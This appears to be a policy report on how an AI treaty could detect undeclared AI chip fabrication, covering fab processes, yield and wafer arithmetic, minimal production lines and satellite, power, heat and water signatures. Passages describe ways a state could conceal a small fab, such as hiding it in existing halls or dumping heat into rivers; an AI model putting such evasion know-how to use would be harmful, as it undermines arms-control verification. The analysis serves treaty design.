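# Detecting Undeclared AI Chip Fabrication

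## How AI chips are made and where a treaty would check

Undeclared AI chip fabrication is the manufacture of artificial intelligence (AI) chips that a state hides from the other members of an international agreement. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted several. Most of the drafts work by counting hardware, because inspectors can count processors but not algorithms. Developers train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of specialized processors. OpenAI used about 25,000 for GPT-4, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023).

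The count is accurate only if it includes every new chip. A state that could make AI chips in secret could truthfully report all of its known hardware and still build a forbidden computer from the secret chips. How hard it would be to make chips in secret depends first on how a chip factory works.

### From blank wafer to finished module

Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, owns no factory. It sends its designs to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Its H100, released in 2022, is a useful example because analysts also measure computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. Buyers call the H100 a chip, but it is a module with one processor die in the middle and up to six stacks of memory around it. The die is a rectangle of silicon of about 8 square centimeters.

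The fab starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across, usually from one of a few suppliers led by the Japanese companies Shin-Etsu and SUMCO. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine, or scanner, then shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, a kind of stencil that carries the pattern for one layer. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and an etching machine cuts away the material under the gaps. Deposition machines add new films of insulator or metal. Other tools implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and wash it. The wafer then goes back to the scanner for its next layer. The fab builds the transistors first, then the wiring above them. The whole sequence takes hundreds of steps, almost all automated.

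Few companies supply these machines. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the most advanced scanners. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead in etching and deposition, though Grunewald and Phenicie already noted in 2023 that the Chinese firms Naura and AMEC had made substantial advances there. Fab ownership is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips (chips that compute rather than store data), according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

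Saws then cut the wafer into dies, and test machines, mostly from Advantest in Japan and Teradyne in the United States, sort the working dies from the defective ones. A working die needs memory beside it before it can be used for AI. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies with vertical connections through the silicon, which let the processor read and write data much faster than it could with ordinary memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. The last difficult step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the HBM stacks on a shared base. TSMC dominates this step too, with a technique called CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. The finished module gets a final test at extreme temperatures and voltages before it goes into a server.

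Some of these steps are much more specific to AI than others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Counting HBM stacks is therefore close to counting AI chips, but an inspector counting advanced wafers would have to separate the AI dies from the parts for phones and other computers that make up most of the output.

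### Why finer nodes are harder

Manufacturers call each generation of chipmaking process a node and name it with a number, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm. The number once matched a physical dimension but is now a generation label, like the "4G" and "5G" of phone networks. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area. In this report, legacy nodes are those at 28 nm and above. Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's 5 nm process.

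Finer nodes are difficult to make because of the wavelength of the light used to print them. The closest line spacing a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly 2 × k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25. The best machines below the top tier use immersion DUV, deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm that passes through a film of water, with an aperture of 1.35. Their theoretical limit is 71 nm, and fabs achieve nearer 80 nm in practice. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses light of 13.5 nm. With the usual aperture of 0.33, its limit is about 20 nm, and around 30 nm is realistic in production.

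The tightest wiring repeats about every 40 nm in a 7 nm-class chip and about every 30 nm in a 5 nm-class chip. EUV can print both in a single exposure. Immersion DUV can only print wiring that repeats every 80 nm or so in one exposure, so the fab has to split the layer into several patterns and print them in turn (multi-patterning). Two patterns are just enough for the 7 nm class, and the 5 nm class needs three or four.

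Each extra exposure requires its own coating, development, etching and cleaning, and every pattern must align with the previous one to within a few nanometers. Fabs can avoid part of the alignment problem by printing one set of lines, depositing a thin film along the sides of each line and etching away the core, which leaves two lines where there was one. Repeating the process gives four. But the fab then needs further exposures to trim the lines, and the process relies more on deposition and etching, so a fab without EUV also needs more deposition and etching machines.

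Defects also reduce yield, the share of dies that work. They occur more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to have one. In the simplest model, yield equals e^(−A × D), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. For a die of 8 square centimeters, one fatal defect per 10 square centimeters gives a yield of about 45%. Twice as many defects cut it to about 20%. Designers recover some of the loss by switching off faulty blocks and selling the rest of the die. More steps mean more chances for a defect. If each of 100 additional steps ruined one die in a thousand, together they would ruin nearly a tenth of the output.

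EUV machines sell for well over $100 million each, and they print with so few photons that random errors become a problem. Having the machines doesn't guarantee high yields. Grunewald and Phenicie cite reported early yields for the 3 nm generation of 10–20% at Samsung and 60–80% at TSMC, though both had EUV. Much of yield comes from experience, which a hidden producer would have trouble buying.

EUV is not strictly necessary. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, brought a 7 nm-class process to volume production in 2023 using foreign immersion machines and no EUV, about five years after TSMC reached the same class. A government that wants chips for strategic reasons may accept a yield too poor for a company that has to make a profit. An agreement that tracked only EUV machines would miss chips made without them.

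### What the proposals would monitor

The draft that covers chip production most fully is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants a long halt to the most advanced AI development. Under the draft, any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, must be in a declared facility, meaning one that its government has reported to the agreement's technical body.

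Article VI covers the supply of new chips. The technical body would monitor the fabrication of logic dies and HBM, then testing, packaging and assembly, and would track each new AI chip until it is installed in a declared facility. If it cannot track a plant's output, the plant must stop making AI chips. The council of leading states may also cap yearly production to keep any member from building the capacity for a short breakout time, which is the time from a decision to cheat to a strategically useful number of chips. Scher and colleagues discuss a ban on making any new AI chips as a fallback if these measures proved unworkable. Inspectors would still have to check that fabs were making something else.

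Article VI treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Members may sell each other AI chips with a presumption of approval, though the chips are tracked. Equipment has no such presumption, and each transfer needs the consensus of the council, which weighs the risk that the buyer will divert the machines or leave the agreement. Exports of either to non-members face a presumption of denial. Equipment is treated more strictly because a production line can make chips for many years, while a chip adds to a country's computing power for only a few years before it wears out or becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a country that joins, builds up a supply chain as a member in good standing, and then withdraws.

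The draft is weak here because another paragraph of the same article lets members freely trade "non-AI" advanced chips and the equipment that makes them. Fabs print phone processors and AI dies with the same scanners, and Scher and colleagues note that some processes serve both. They leave the definitions to an unwritten annex. If negotiators defined the AI category narrowly, a member could import a full set of machines for a phone-chip fab without asking the council.

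Most other proposals pay less attention to the machines. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include tracking of chip production, three include fab inspections, and only two, including MIRI's draft, include export controls on fab equipment. The omission is odd because the early case for counting chips depended on monitoring chipmaking machines. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit argued that counting the world's cutting-edge chips might be fairly simple, since fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at 14 nm or below. But other countries would have to be able to detect each new fab, for instance by watching the supply of lithography equipment. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker proposed accounting for chipmaking machines as well as chips at the sites where states dismantle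 them.

Later work concentrates on what happens to a chip after it leaves the fab. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that inspectors check the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's AI governance program, Harack, Trager and colleagues also focus on hardware, pointing out that chips, as physical objects, are easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms. They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after about five years of serious effort.

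### Why the proposals follow the supply chain

Searching directly for secret data centers works only for very large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, the power draw of some 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that size, the cooling equipment looks out of place on a modest building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has the same rooftop chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container. A classifier they cite found every facility above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. These figures also apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site.

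Small sites matter because a forbidden training run may not have to happen in one place. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart worry that a run could be spread over, say, 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. One such site draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Harack and colleagues include the same possibility in their analysis as a deliberately pessimistic assumption. Scher and Thiergart add that over 80% of data center power goes to work other than AI, so a treaty that targeted buildings would require inspectors to visit thousands of irrelevant sites, some of them running classified government networks. Chips, by contrast, start out in fewer than 20 fabs.

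Baker and colleagues reach a similar ranking. They list satellite images and inspections of suspect sites only as supplements, since a determined state could build a data center underground or disguise it as another kind of facility.

The argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but it depends entirely on monitoring the fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if every new chip enters monitoring, states need to search for hidden hardware only once, when the agreement begins, because some owners may be concealing old stock. But a single undeclared source of chips would keep supplying hidden data centers too small for satellites to detect for as long as it ran. Building locks into chips to prevent forbidden uses would not help, because a hidden producer would leave the locks out. Baker and colleagues accept that such locks give assurance only after someone has found the fabs, and note that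 a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part.

### Three routes to undeclared chips

The most obvious way around the count is a secret fab, either built from nothing or converted from a plant that makes something else. Koopmanschap and Barten hold that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because of the size and complexity involved, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking EUV machines and other critical components would probably prevent covert production for years, unless alternative ways of making chips become viable or very capable AI systems help to develop them. These judgments are based on how few suppliers exist. Neither work estimates how many machines, how much floor space or how much electricity a hidden fab would need, all of which depend heavily on how many chips the cheating state wants.

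A state could also skip construction and run secret production in a declared fab. Because AI chips are a small share of advanced logic production, a batch of AI dies could go unnoticed among far larger volumes of phone processors unless someone checked what was on the wafers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts a possibly loosely similar case, the allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, despite American export controls. The alleged deception there concerned the customer's identity, and the fab had no reason to hide its own output. In a treaty violation, the fab's owner and government would both be involved, so the people most likely to notice a false order would be helping to hide it, although inspectors would be present in the fab.

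The remaining source is production by a state outside the agreement. Such a state violates no commitment and may not bother to hide its fabs, so other governments would focus less on finding them than on estimating how many chips they make and where the chips go. The MIRI draft would deny such a state chips and equipment, which works only against a country that depends on imported tools. China is the obvious exception, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge its emerging domestic supply chain as a caveat to their optimism. Their plan has China as a founding member, which would put its known fabs under inspection, but Chinese toolmakers could still equip a secret fab with machines that appear in no Western sales record.

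## How much factory a hidden supply of AI chips needs

The size of a hidden fab depends on how many chips the state wants from it. A target of 100,000 H100-equivalents a year would be about 0.4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, and under 4% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China can already use. It would still be a serious violation. GPT-4 was trained on a cluster of 25,000 Nvidia A100s, each worth about a third of an H100, so one year's output would equal about a dozen such clusters. The state could also spread the chips over a hundred sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents, each too small for satellites to pick out.

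### From chips to wafers

The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is approximately

N = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where N is the number of candidate dies, d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die. The second subtracts the dies that the edge cuts off, by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. For a 300 mm wafer and the H100's die of 814 mm², the two terms are 86.8 and 23.4, which leaves about 63 candidates.

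Under the yield model given earlier, the share of these dies that work is Y = exp(−A·D), where A is the die's area in square centimeters and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. At D = 0.1, a good figure for a mature process, Y is 44% and about 28 of the 63 dies work. Meeting the target then requires about 3,600 wafers a year, or 300 wafer starts a month. TSMC processes around 1.3 million wafers a month across all its nodes, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

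A fivefold increase in defect density, to D = 0.5, cuts the yield to 1.7%, or barely one good die per wafer. The factory then needs 26 times the capacity, roughly 7,700 wafer starts a month.

The bad case is probably too pessimistic. Defects tend to cluster, so some dies have several and others none, and the exponential formula therefore underestimates the yield of large dies. A common alternative is Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α), in which a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 3, the yield at D = 0.5 is 7.6% and the need falls to about 1,700 wafer starts, while the good case hardly changes.

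The larger correction comes from salvage, which means switching off a die's faulty blocks. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that Nvidia builds in spare parts and fuses for this purpose. The H100's die has 144 identical processing blocks and Nvidia switches on at most 132, so a die can have 12 faulty blocks and still be a full H100.

If half of the die consists of such blocks and a defect anywhere else is fatal, only half of the area counts against the yield, which becomes exp(−A·D/2). At D = 0.1, the number of wafer starts needed falls from 300 to 200. At D = 0.5, it falls from 7,700 to about 1,000. Salvage therefore helps producers with the worst processes most, and a hidden fab is likely to be one of them. A cheating state can salvage more dies than Nvidia because it has no customers who expect a uniform product. It can install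 a die with a third of its blocks dead and count it as two-thirds of a chip.

### The same sum for a Chinese chip

The H100 figures describe a fab that works about as well as TSMC's. SMIC is a more realistic model for a secret line, and the best-documented AI chip of its class is Huawei's Ascend 910C, the company's top model in 2025. It joins two dies of about 665 mm² each. ChinaTalk counts 650,000 of these chips as 499,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.77 each on paper. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, found that the chip performs about 60% as well as an H100. The target therefore takes 130,000 modules on paper or 167,000 in practice, and twice as many dies.

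Evidence on SMIC's yield is thin and secondhand. In *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, the technology news site Tom's Hardware relayed a 20% yield for the earlier 910B. It doubted that this was the total yield, and guessed that 20% of the dies were flawless and that many of the others could run at lower performance. In a later article on Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer that also uses SMIC, Tom's Hardware again put the failures at four dies out of five.

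Epoch AI's arithmetic offers a rough check. If a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor yields 70%, its process has about 0.26 fatal defects per square centimeter. At that defect density, a 665 mm² die would yield 18%. Because the 70% is Epoch AI's assumption, the agreement shows only that the numbers are consistent with each other.

A wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 mm², and at 20% yield 16 of them work. Making the 260,000 dies needed on paper takes about 1,400 wafer starts a month. Some modules also fail when the fab joins the dies and memory. If 80% succeed, as Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, the fab needs 1,700 wafer starts a month, or 2,200 at the performance DeepSeek measured. If the fab could salvage half of the rejected dies and run them at three-quarters of full speed, the 1,700 would fall to about 700.

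Huawei has since moved to smaller dies, which the yield formula predicts are more likely to work. Its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 mm² each and delivers about half the performance of an H100. At the defect density implied by a 20% yield for the 910C, 38% of these dies would work, or about 54 per wafer. Meeting the target would then take 600 wafer starts a month before packaging losses, less than half as many as with the more powerful 910C.

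According to Epoch AI, the 950 uses SMIC's newest process, N+3, and one version was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. In March, the chip-analysis firm TechInsights judged in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that N+3 would not be viable for data center chips because yields would be too low. The smaller dies help explain this apparent contradiction. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) pointed to smaller dies joined by advanced packaging as a way around the low yields. This approach requires more packaging work per unit of computing power.

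### How much advanced capacity SMIC has

SMIC can now print features nearly as fine as a hidden producer would want. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis cut open Huawei's SMIC-made Kirin 9030 phone processor and measured 113 million transistors per square millimeter (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*), compared with 108 million for TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. SMIC needs harder patterning to reach this density. Its tightest wiring repeats every 32.5 nm, which takes two successive rounds of the film-on-sidewall technique, while N6's repeats about every 40 nm and takes one.

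Estimates of China's advanced chip capacity disagree. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls the estimate conservative. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported less than 20,000 for all of China in February 2026, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). The bank UBS gives 30,000–50,000 for 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* interprets that figure as covering everything from 28 nm down. UBS's phrase "combined capacity expansion" might also mean added capacity rather than the total.

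Demand helps show which figure is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026. If SMIC made all the dies, at the yields above, they would take a little under 8,000 wafer starts a month. Thirty million phone processors would take about the same number. Even Nikkei's figure would cover both, but with little capacity left for anyone else. Fifteen Chinese chip designers are competing for the same limited 7 nm-class capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). The shortage suggests that usable output may be closer to the low estimates, but a rush of orders could also fill a large fab.

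A hidden supply of 1,700 wafers a month is between 3% and 9% of these totals for China's advanced capacity. Inspectors who didn't know the total to within 10% could not find a supply that small by comparing totals.

SMIC is also no longer the only company with the skill to make advanced chips. STEEL Team and colleagues report that, at the government's direction, SMIC is licensing its N+3 process and the previous one, N+2, to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. heise online expects Hua Hong to reach several thousand 7 nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei is adding two dedicated fabs that could produce more than comparable SMIC lines once fully running. A state could therefore draw on several companies to staff a secret line.

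### The smallest complete line

A state that wants only a modest supply of AI chips cannot shrink its hidden fab in proportion, because the chipmaking tools limit how small the fab can be. The scanner is not the tool that sets this limit.

ASML rates its NXT:1980 immersion scanner at 275 wafers an hour, and Patel and colleagues describe the machine as capable of 7 nm-class logic. If a wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, a plausible round number for a 7 nm-class process without EUV, then 300 wafers a month need 12,000 exposures, which one scanner could do in about 44 hours. A line starting 1,700 wafers a month would occupy the scanner for about ten days a month, or twenty at half the rated speed.

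But a scanner only prints patterns, and the other steps need their own machines, often of several kinds. Silicon, insulators and metals each need a separate etcher, and the line also needs furnaces, copper plating baths, and instruments that check alignment and look for defects. Few of these machines can do another's job. Copper ruins transistors, for example, so fabs keep the tools that handle it away from the tools that make transistors. A prudent operator would want two of most machines, because one breakdown would otherwise stop the line.

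Each kind of tool can support a certain number of wafer starts:

W = r·h / n

where W is wafer starts per month, r is the number of wafers the tool processes per hour, h is its productive hours per month and n is how many times each wafer visits it. Take a fairly slow deposition tool that handles 20 wafers an hour, runs 500 hours a month and sees each wafer 20 times. It supports 500 wafer starts. A line of 1,700 needs four of them. A line of 300 needs one, and so does a line of 30.

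Below a few hundred wafers a month, the list of machines hardly gets shorter. In the illustrative example, the smallest sensible line starts 500 wafers a month. With a TSMC-like defect density, it would make about 167,000 H100-equivalents a year. At the 910C's yield, it would make about 37,000, before packaging losses. A state that assembles a complete line therefore gets a strategically useful supply almost automatically, provided it can raise the yield, which is slow on a small line.

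Even a chipmaker with money, engineers and state backing can struggle to use the tools it has if others are missing. In 2026, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key equipment before it could obtain the supporting equipment. As a result, the tools it had "may not be able to form production lines this year," as Tom's Hardware quoted him. Zhao was describing a commercial expansion, so his remark doesn't show how small a complete line could be.

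The closest existing equivalent to a minimal line is a pilot line, where a company develops a process at low volume. Tom's Hardware reports that two Huawei-linked companies, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, are building pilot lines or development capacity, some of it for nodes below 10 nm. If an agreement exempted research lines from inspection because of their small output, it would exempt roughly the kind of factory a cheater needs.

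The same reasoning sets a minimum size for the building and its power supply. Satellites might detect outward signs of both. Memory needs its own production line, which requires a separate calculation.

### What older nodes would cost

A state without 7 nm-class tools could use an older process. Published specifications of two well-known chips show roughly what it would give up.

Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, used TSMC's 12 nm process, a refinement of the 16 nm generation. Its die is nearly the same size as the H100's, but it performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with the H100's 989 trillion. Eight V100s therefore equal one H100-equivalent, and together they draw 2,400 watts, compared with 700 for the H100.

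The best example at 28 nm is Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which the company began using in 2015. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second on a die of at most 331 mm² and was rated at 75 watts. Matching an H100's integer speed takes between 21 and 22 of these TPUs, which together use about 7,100 mm² of silicon and 1,600 watts. This comparison is too favorable to 28 nm because the TPU could only run models that were already trained. It lacked the floating-point circuits that training requires, and its memory was very slow.

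| Chip | Node | Die area | Candidates per wafer | Yield | Dies per H100-equivalent | Wafer starts a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, D = 0.1 | 5 nm class | 814 mm² | 63 | 44% | 1 | 300 |
| H100, D = 0.5 | 5 nm class | 814 mm² | 63 | 1.7% | 1 | 7,700 |
| Ascend 910C | 7 nm class | 665 mm² | 80 | 20% | 2.6 | 1,400 |
| Ascend 950 | 7 nm class | 400 mm² | 143 | 38% | 4.0 | 600 |
| V100, D = 0.1 | 12 nm | 815 mm² | 63 | 44% | 7.9 | 2,400 |
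| Google's first TPU, D = 0.1 | 28 nm | 331 mm² | 177 | 72% | 21.5 | 1,400 |

*Wafer starts for 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, without salvage or packaging losses.*

The older chips need surprisingly few wafers because a mature process has few defects, which makes up for much of the disadvantage of its larger features. By wafer count alone, a well-run 12 nm line is not far behind a 7 nm-class line that discards four out of five dies.

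A state designing a chip today would also need fewer wafers than the table suggests, because it could use modern design ideas on the old process. According to Grunewald and Phenicie, Nvidia credits smaller transistors with a 2.5-fold gain in the speed of running AI models over a decade, and design changes with a 400-fold gain. Much of the design gain comes from calculating with fewer digits. With the number format fixed at 16 bits, an unpublished estimate cited by Grunewald and Phenicie puts the gains at 4.9-fold from smaller transistors and 7.2-fold from design. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a V100 has 21 billion, so a copy of the H100's design at 12 nm would need about four V100-sized dies instead of eight, if it ran at a similar speed. That would cut the wafer need to about 1,100 a month.

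China has far more old capacity than the 2,400 wafer starts a month needed for V100-class chips. SMIC's total reached about 1.1 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to AnySilicon. That is about 490,000 wafers at 300 mm, so the V100-class chips would take half a percent of it. Much of this capacity is older than 28 nm and can't be used for these chips, and public figures don't separate 14 nm well. But SMIC expected to add about 40,000 wafers of monthly capacity in 2026 alone.

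Idle machines are scarcer. TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that SMIC was running at 93.7% of capacity and Hua Hong at 102.8%. Even so, the unused 6% at SMIC comes to about 30,000 wafers a month, spread over many lines and nodes. A government could also free up machines by telling a fab to turn customers away.

So the drawbacks of old nodes are mainly outside the fab. A year's output of V100-class chips would draw about 240 megawatts before cooling, compared with 70 for H100s with the same total computing power. A 10-megawatt data center, the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, would hold some 3,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000, so the cheater would need more than three times as many sites of that size. Each V100-class die would also need its own memory, packaging and network links.

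### When quantity can replace quality

A treaty violator needs only enough computing power for one forbidden project, so it doesn't have to match Nvidia. McGuire argues that Huawei cannot make up for weaker chips with larger numbers, and estimates that even a hundredfold increase in its production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's total. That is a sound argument about commercial competition, but it doesn't rule out a hidden supply large enough for one project.

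Whether many weak chips can replace fewer strong ones depends on the work. The work of running a trained model is easy to divide, because separate copies can serve separate requests without exchanging data. If the model fits in the memory of a small group of chips, twice as many groups give twice the output. Old chips could then replace new ones directly, but they would use more electricity.

Training is harder because the chips must constantly exchange results, and the time they spend waiting grows with their number. Huawei has tried to solve this by networking many chips into one system. One system joins 384 Ascend chips, and a planned one would join 8,192, though distant chips would communicate more slowly than neighbors. Epoch AI thinks some models would suit such a system, particularly those that spread many small specialized parts across the chips. It also reports that DeepSeek failed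 to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Immature software probably explains more of that failure than the 7 nm process does.

Older chips can train large models. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on V100s, which are 12 nm chips. The V100 has become obsolete because the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, by McGuire's figure. If a state's needs grew at that rate, a secret 12 nm line that met them in one year would supply less than a quarter of them in the next. Under an agreement that stopped this growth, the state's needs would stay constant and old chips would remain useful, so an effective treaty would make legacy fabs more useful to a cheater than they are now.

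## What a chip fab shows to satellites and intelligence services

A large commercial fab is easy to find. Thousands of people spend years building it, and it uses as much electricity as a small city. But a cheating state needs a much smaller production line. At SMIC's reported yields, about 1,700 wafers a month would supply 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, while a large fab starts 50,000 wafers a month. Most of what a fab consumes and releases rises with its wafer count, so methods that detect large fabs can miss a line this small.

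Proposals for AI agreements contain little about where detection fails. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes remote sensing of chip factories among its ten methods but describes it only for data centers. Scher and Thiergart expect satellites to detect fab construction but give no minimum detectable size.

Engineering rules of thumb relate a fab's output to its electricity use, water use and cleanroom area. An advanced wafer takes about 1,500 kWh of electricity and 10 cubic meters of water, and a large fab has about one square meter of cleanroom for each wafer it starts per month. These rules are accurate to within about a factor of two.

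| | Large fab, 50,000 wafers a month | Small line, 300–1,700 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom | 50,000 m² | 2,000–3,000 m² |
| Electricity | 100 MW | 2–6 MW |
| Water | 16,000 m³ a day | 100–600 m³ a day |
| Nitrogen gas | 50,000 m³ an hour | 300–1,700 m³ an hour |
| Nitrogen trifluoride released after treatment | 30 tonnes a year | 0.2–1 tonne a year |
| Staff | 2,000–3,000 | a few hundred |

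A small production line uses more floor space and electricity per wafer than a large one, because it still needs a full set of machines, and its fans and vacuum pumps run even when there are no wafers to process.

### The building

A fab makes chips in a cleanroom, where fans push filtered air down through a perforated floor to carry particles away. The fans and filters sit above the cleanroom, and the level below it holds vacuum pumps, chemical pipes and power supplies. The building is therefore tall, with few windows, and has exhaust stacks and large air intakes on its roof.

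A fab's foundations are more distinctive than its roof. A scanner that aligns patterns to within a few nanometers can't tolerate a shaking floor, so fabs commonly limit floor vibration to about 6 micrometers per second, roughly a fifteenth of what a person can feel. They meet this limit with a thick concrete slab on closely spaced columns. An analyst could probably tell a fab from a warehouse by seeing the column grid from above, but only before the roof went on.

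Satellite images are good at catching construction if someone is already looking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, from cleared ground to roof. In April 2025 the builder announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The study also notes that images of a half-built data center can show how the operator plans to arrange the racks inside.

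Finding an unknown site is much harder, and the study warns that images are poorly suited to it. Detailed images cost from about $15 per square kilometer, so photographing all of China once would cost more than $140 million. Governments have their own satellites, but their analysts also have to choose where to look.

Once finished, a fab looks much like a factory for displays, solar cells or drugs, all of which can need clean air and roof exhausts. Legacy fabs look the same from above as advanced ones. A small line would be even easier to hide. Its 3,000 m² cleanroom, about the size of a large supermarket, would fit inside an existing factory hall, so there would be no new foundations to photograph, although the owner would still need to isolate the scanner's part of the floor.

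### Electricity and heat

A 100 MW fab needs its own substation and high-voltage lines, which are clearly visible in satellite images. Its load is also unusually steady because production runs day and night. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have the same steady demand. American officials have identified 137 large cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A steady load of 2–6 MW is even less informative, since a mid-sized factory or a large hospital can draw that much.

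Other governments would also have trouble getting the data. The grid operator holds the meter readings and would probably cooperate with a cheating state. Wasil and colleagues suggest obtaining grid data through espionage. They also note a simple countermeasure for data centers, putting the site inside a power plant, that would work for a small fab.

Even with an accurate power reading, analysts can infer less about a fab than about a data center. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public sources to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 MW for its AI computers. Analysts who know the type of chip can convert such a figure into computing power. A fab's electricity use is harder to convert into chip output because the energy needed per wafer varies. A 28 nm wafer takes perhaps 600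 kWh and a 7 nm-class wafer made without EUV takes over 1,000 kWh, so a legacy fab and an advanced fab with half the output could use the same amount of electricity. The power estimate may also be imprecise. For Colossus, a data center in Memphis owned by the AI company xAI, estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. Large fabs remove it through cooling towers, which are conspicuous on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. But cooling towers make economic sense only above 5–10 MW, so a small production line can use ordinary air-cooled chillers.

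Thermal cameras can still pick up warm roofs. Landsat's thermal pixels are 100 meters wide, and a small fab with a 3,000 m² roof fills less than a third of one. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, resolves 3.5 meters and would cover the same roof with about 250 pixels. If 2% of a 4 MW load leaked through the roof, the roof would be roughly 2 °C warmer than an unheated neighbor on a still night. A thermal camera could probably detect that difference, but it would also detect any other factory with a night shift.

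Wasil and colleagues consider heat hard to mask, but they list pumping it into a large body of water as one way to evade detection. That would work well for a small production line, since a river carrying 10 cubic meters of water a second would warm by only a tenth of a degree from absorbing 4 MW. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) calculate that ordinary coastal currents could hide the heat of even a 200 MW data center on the seabed. Satellites have tracked a warm plume for 100 km from a Korean nuclear plant, but that plant had a capacity of about 5,900 MW.

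### Water and nitrogen

Fabs rinse wafers after most steps with ultrapure water, which has almost no dissolved minerals or particles. A large fab takes in as much water as 100,000 people use at home, and needs a treatment plant with tanks that analysts can count in satellite images. A small line takes in about as much as a brewery or a dairy, equal to the home use of 700 to 4,000 people. Recycling can reduce that further.

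The chemicals in a fab's wastewater are more revealing than its volume. They include fluoride, copper and traces of lithography developer, a combination that few industries other than chip and display manufacturing discharge. Detecting them requires a sample from the sewer or river, however, and a good treatment plant removes most of them.

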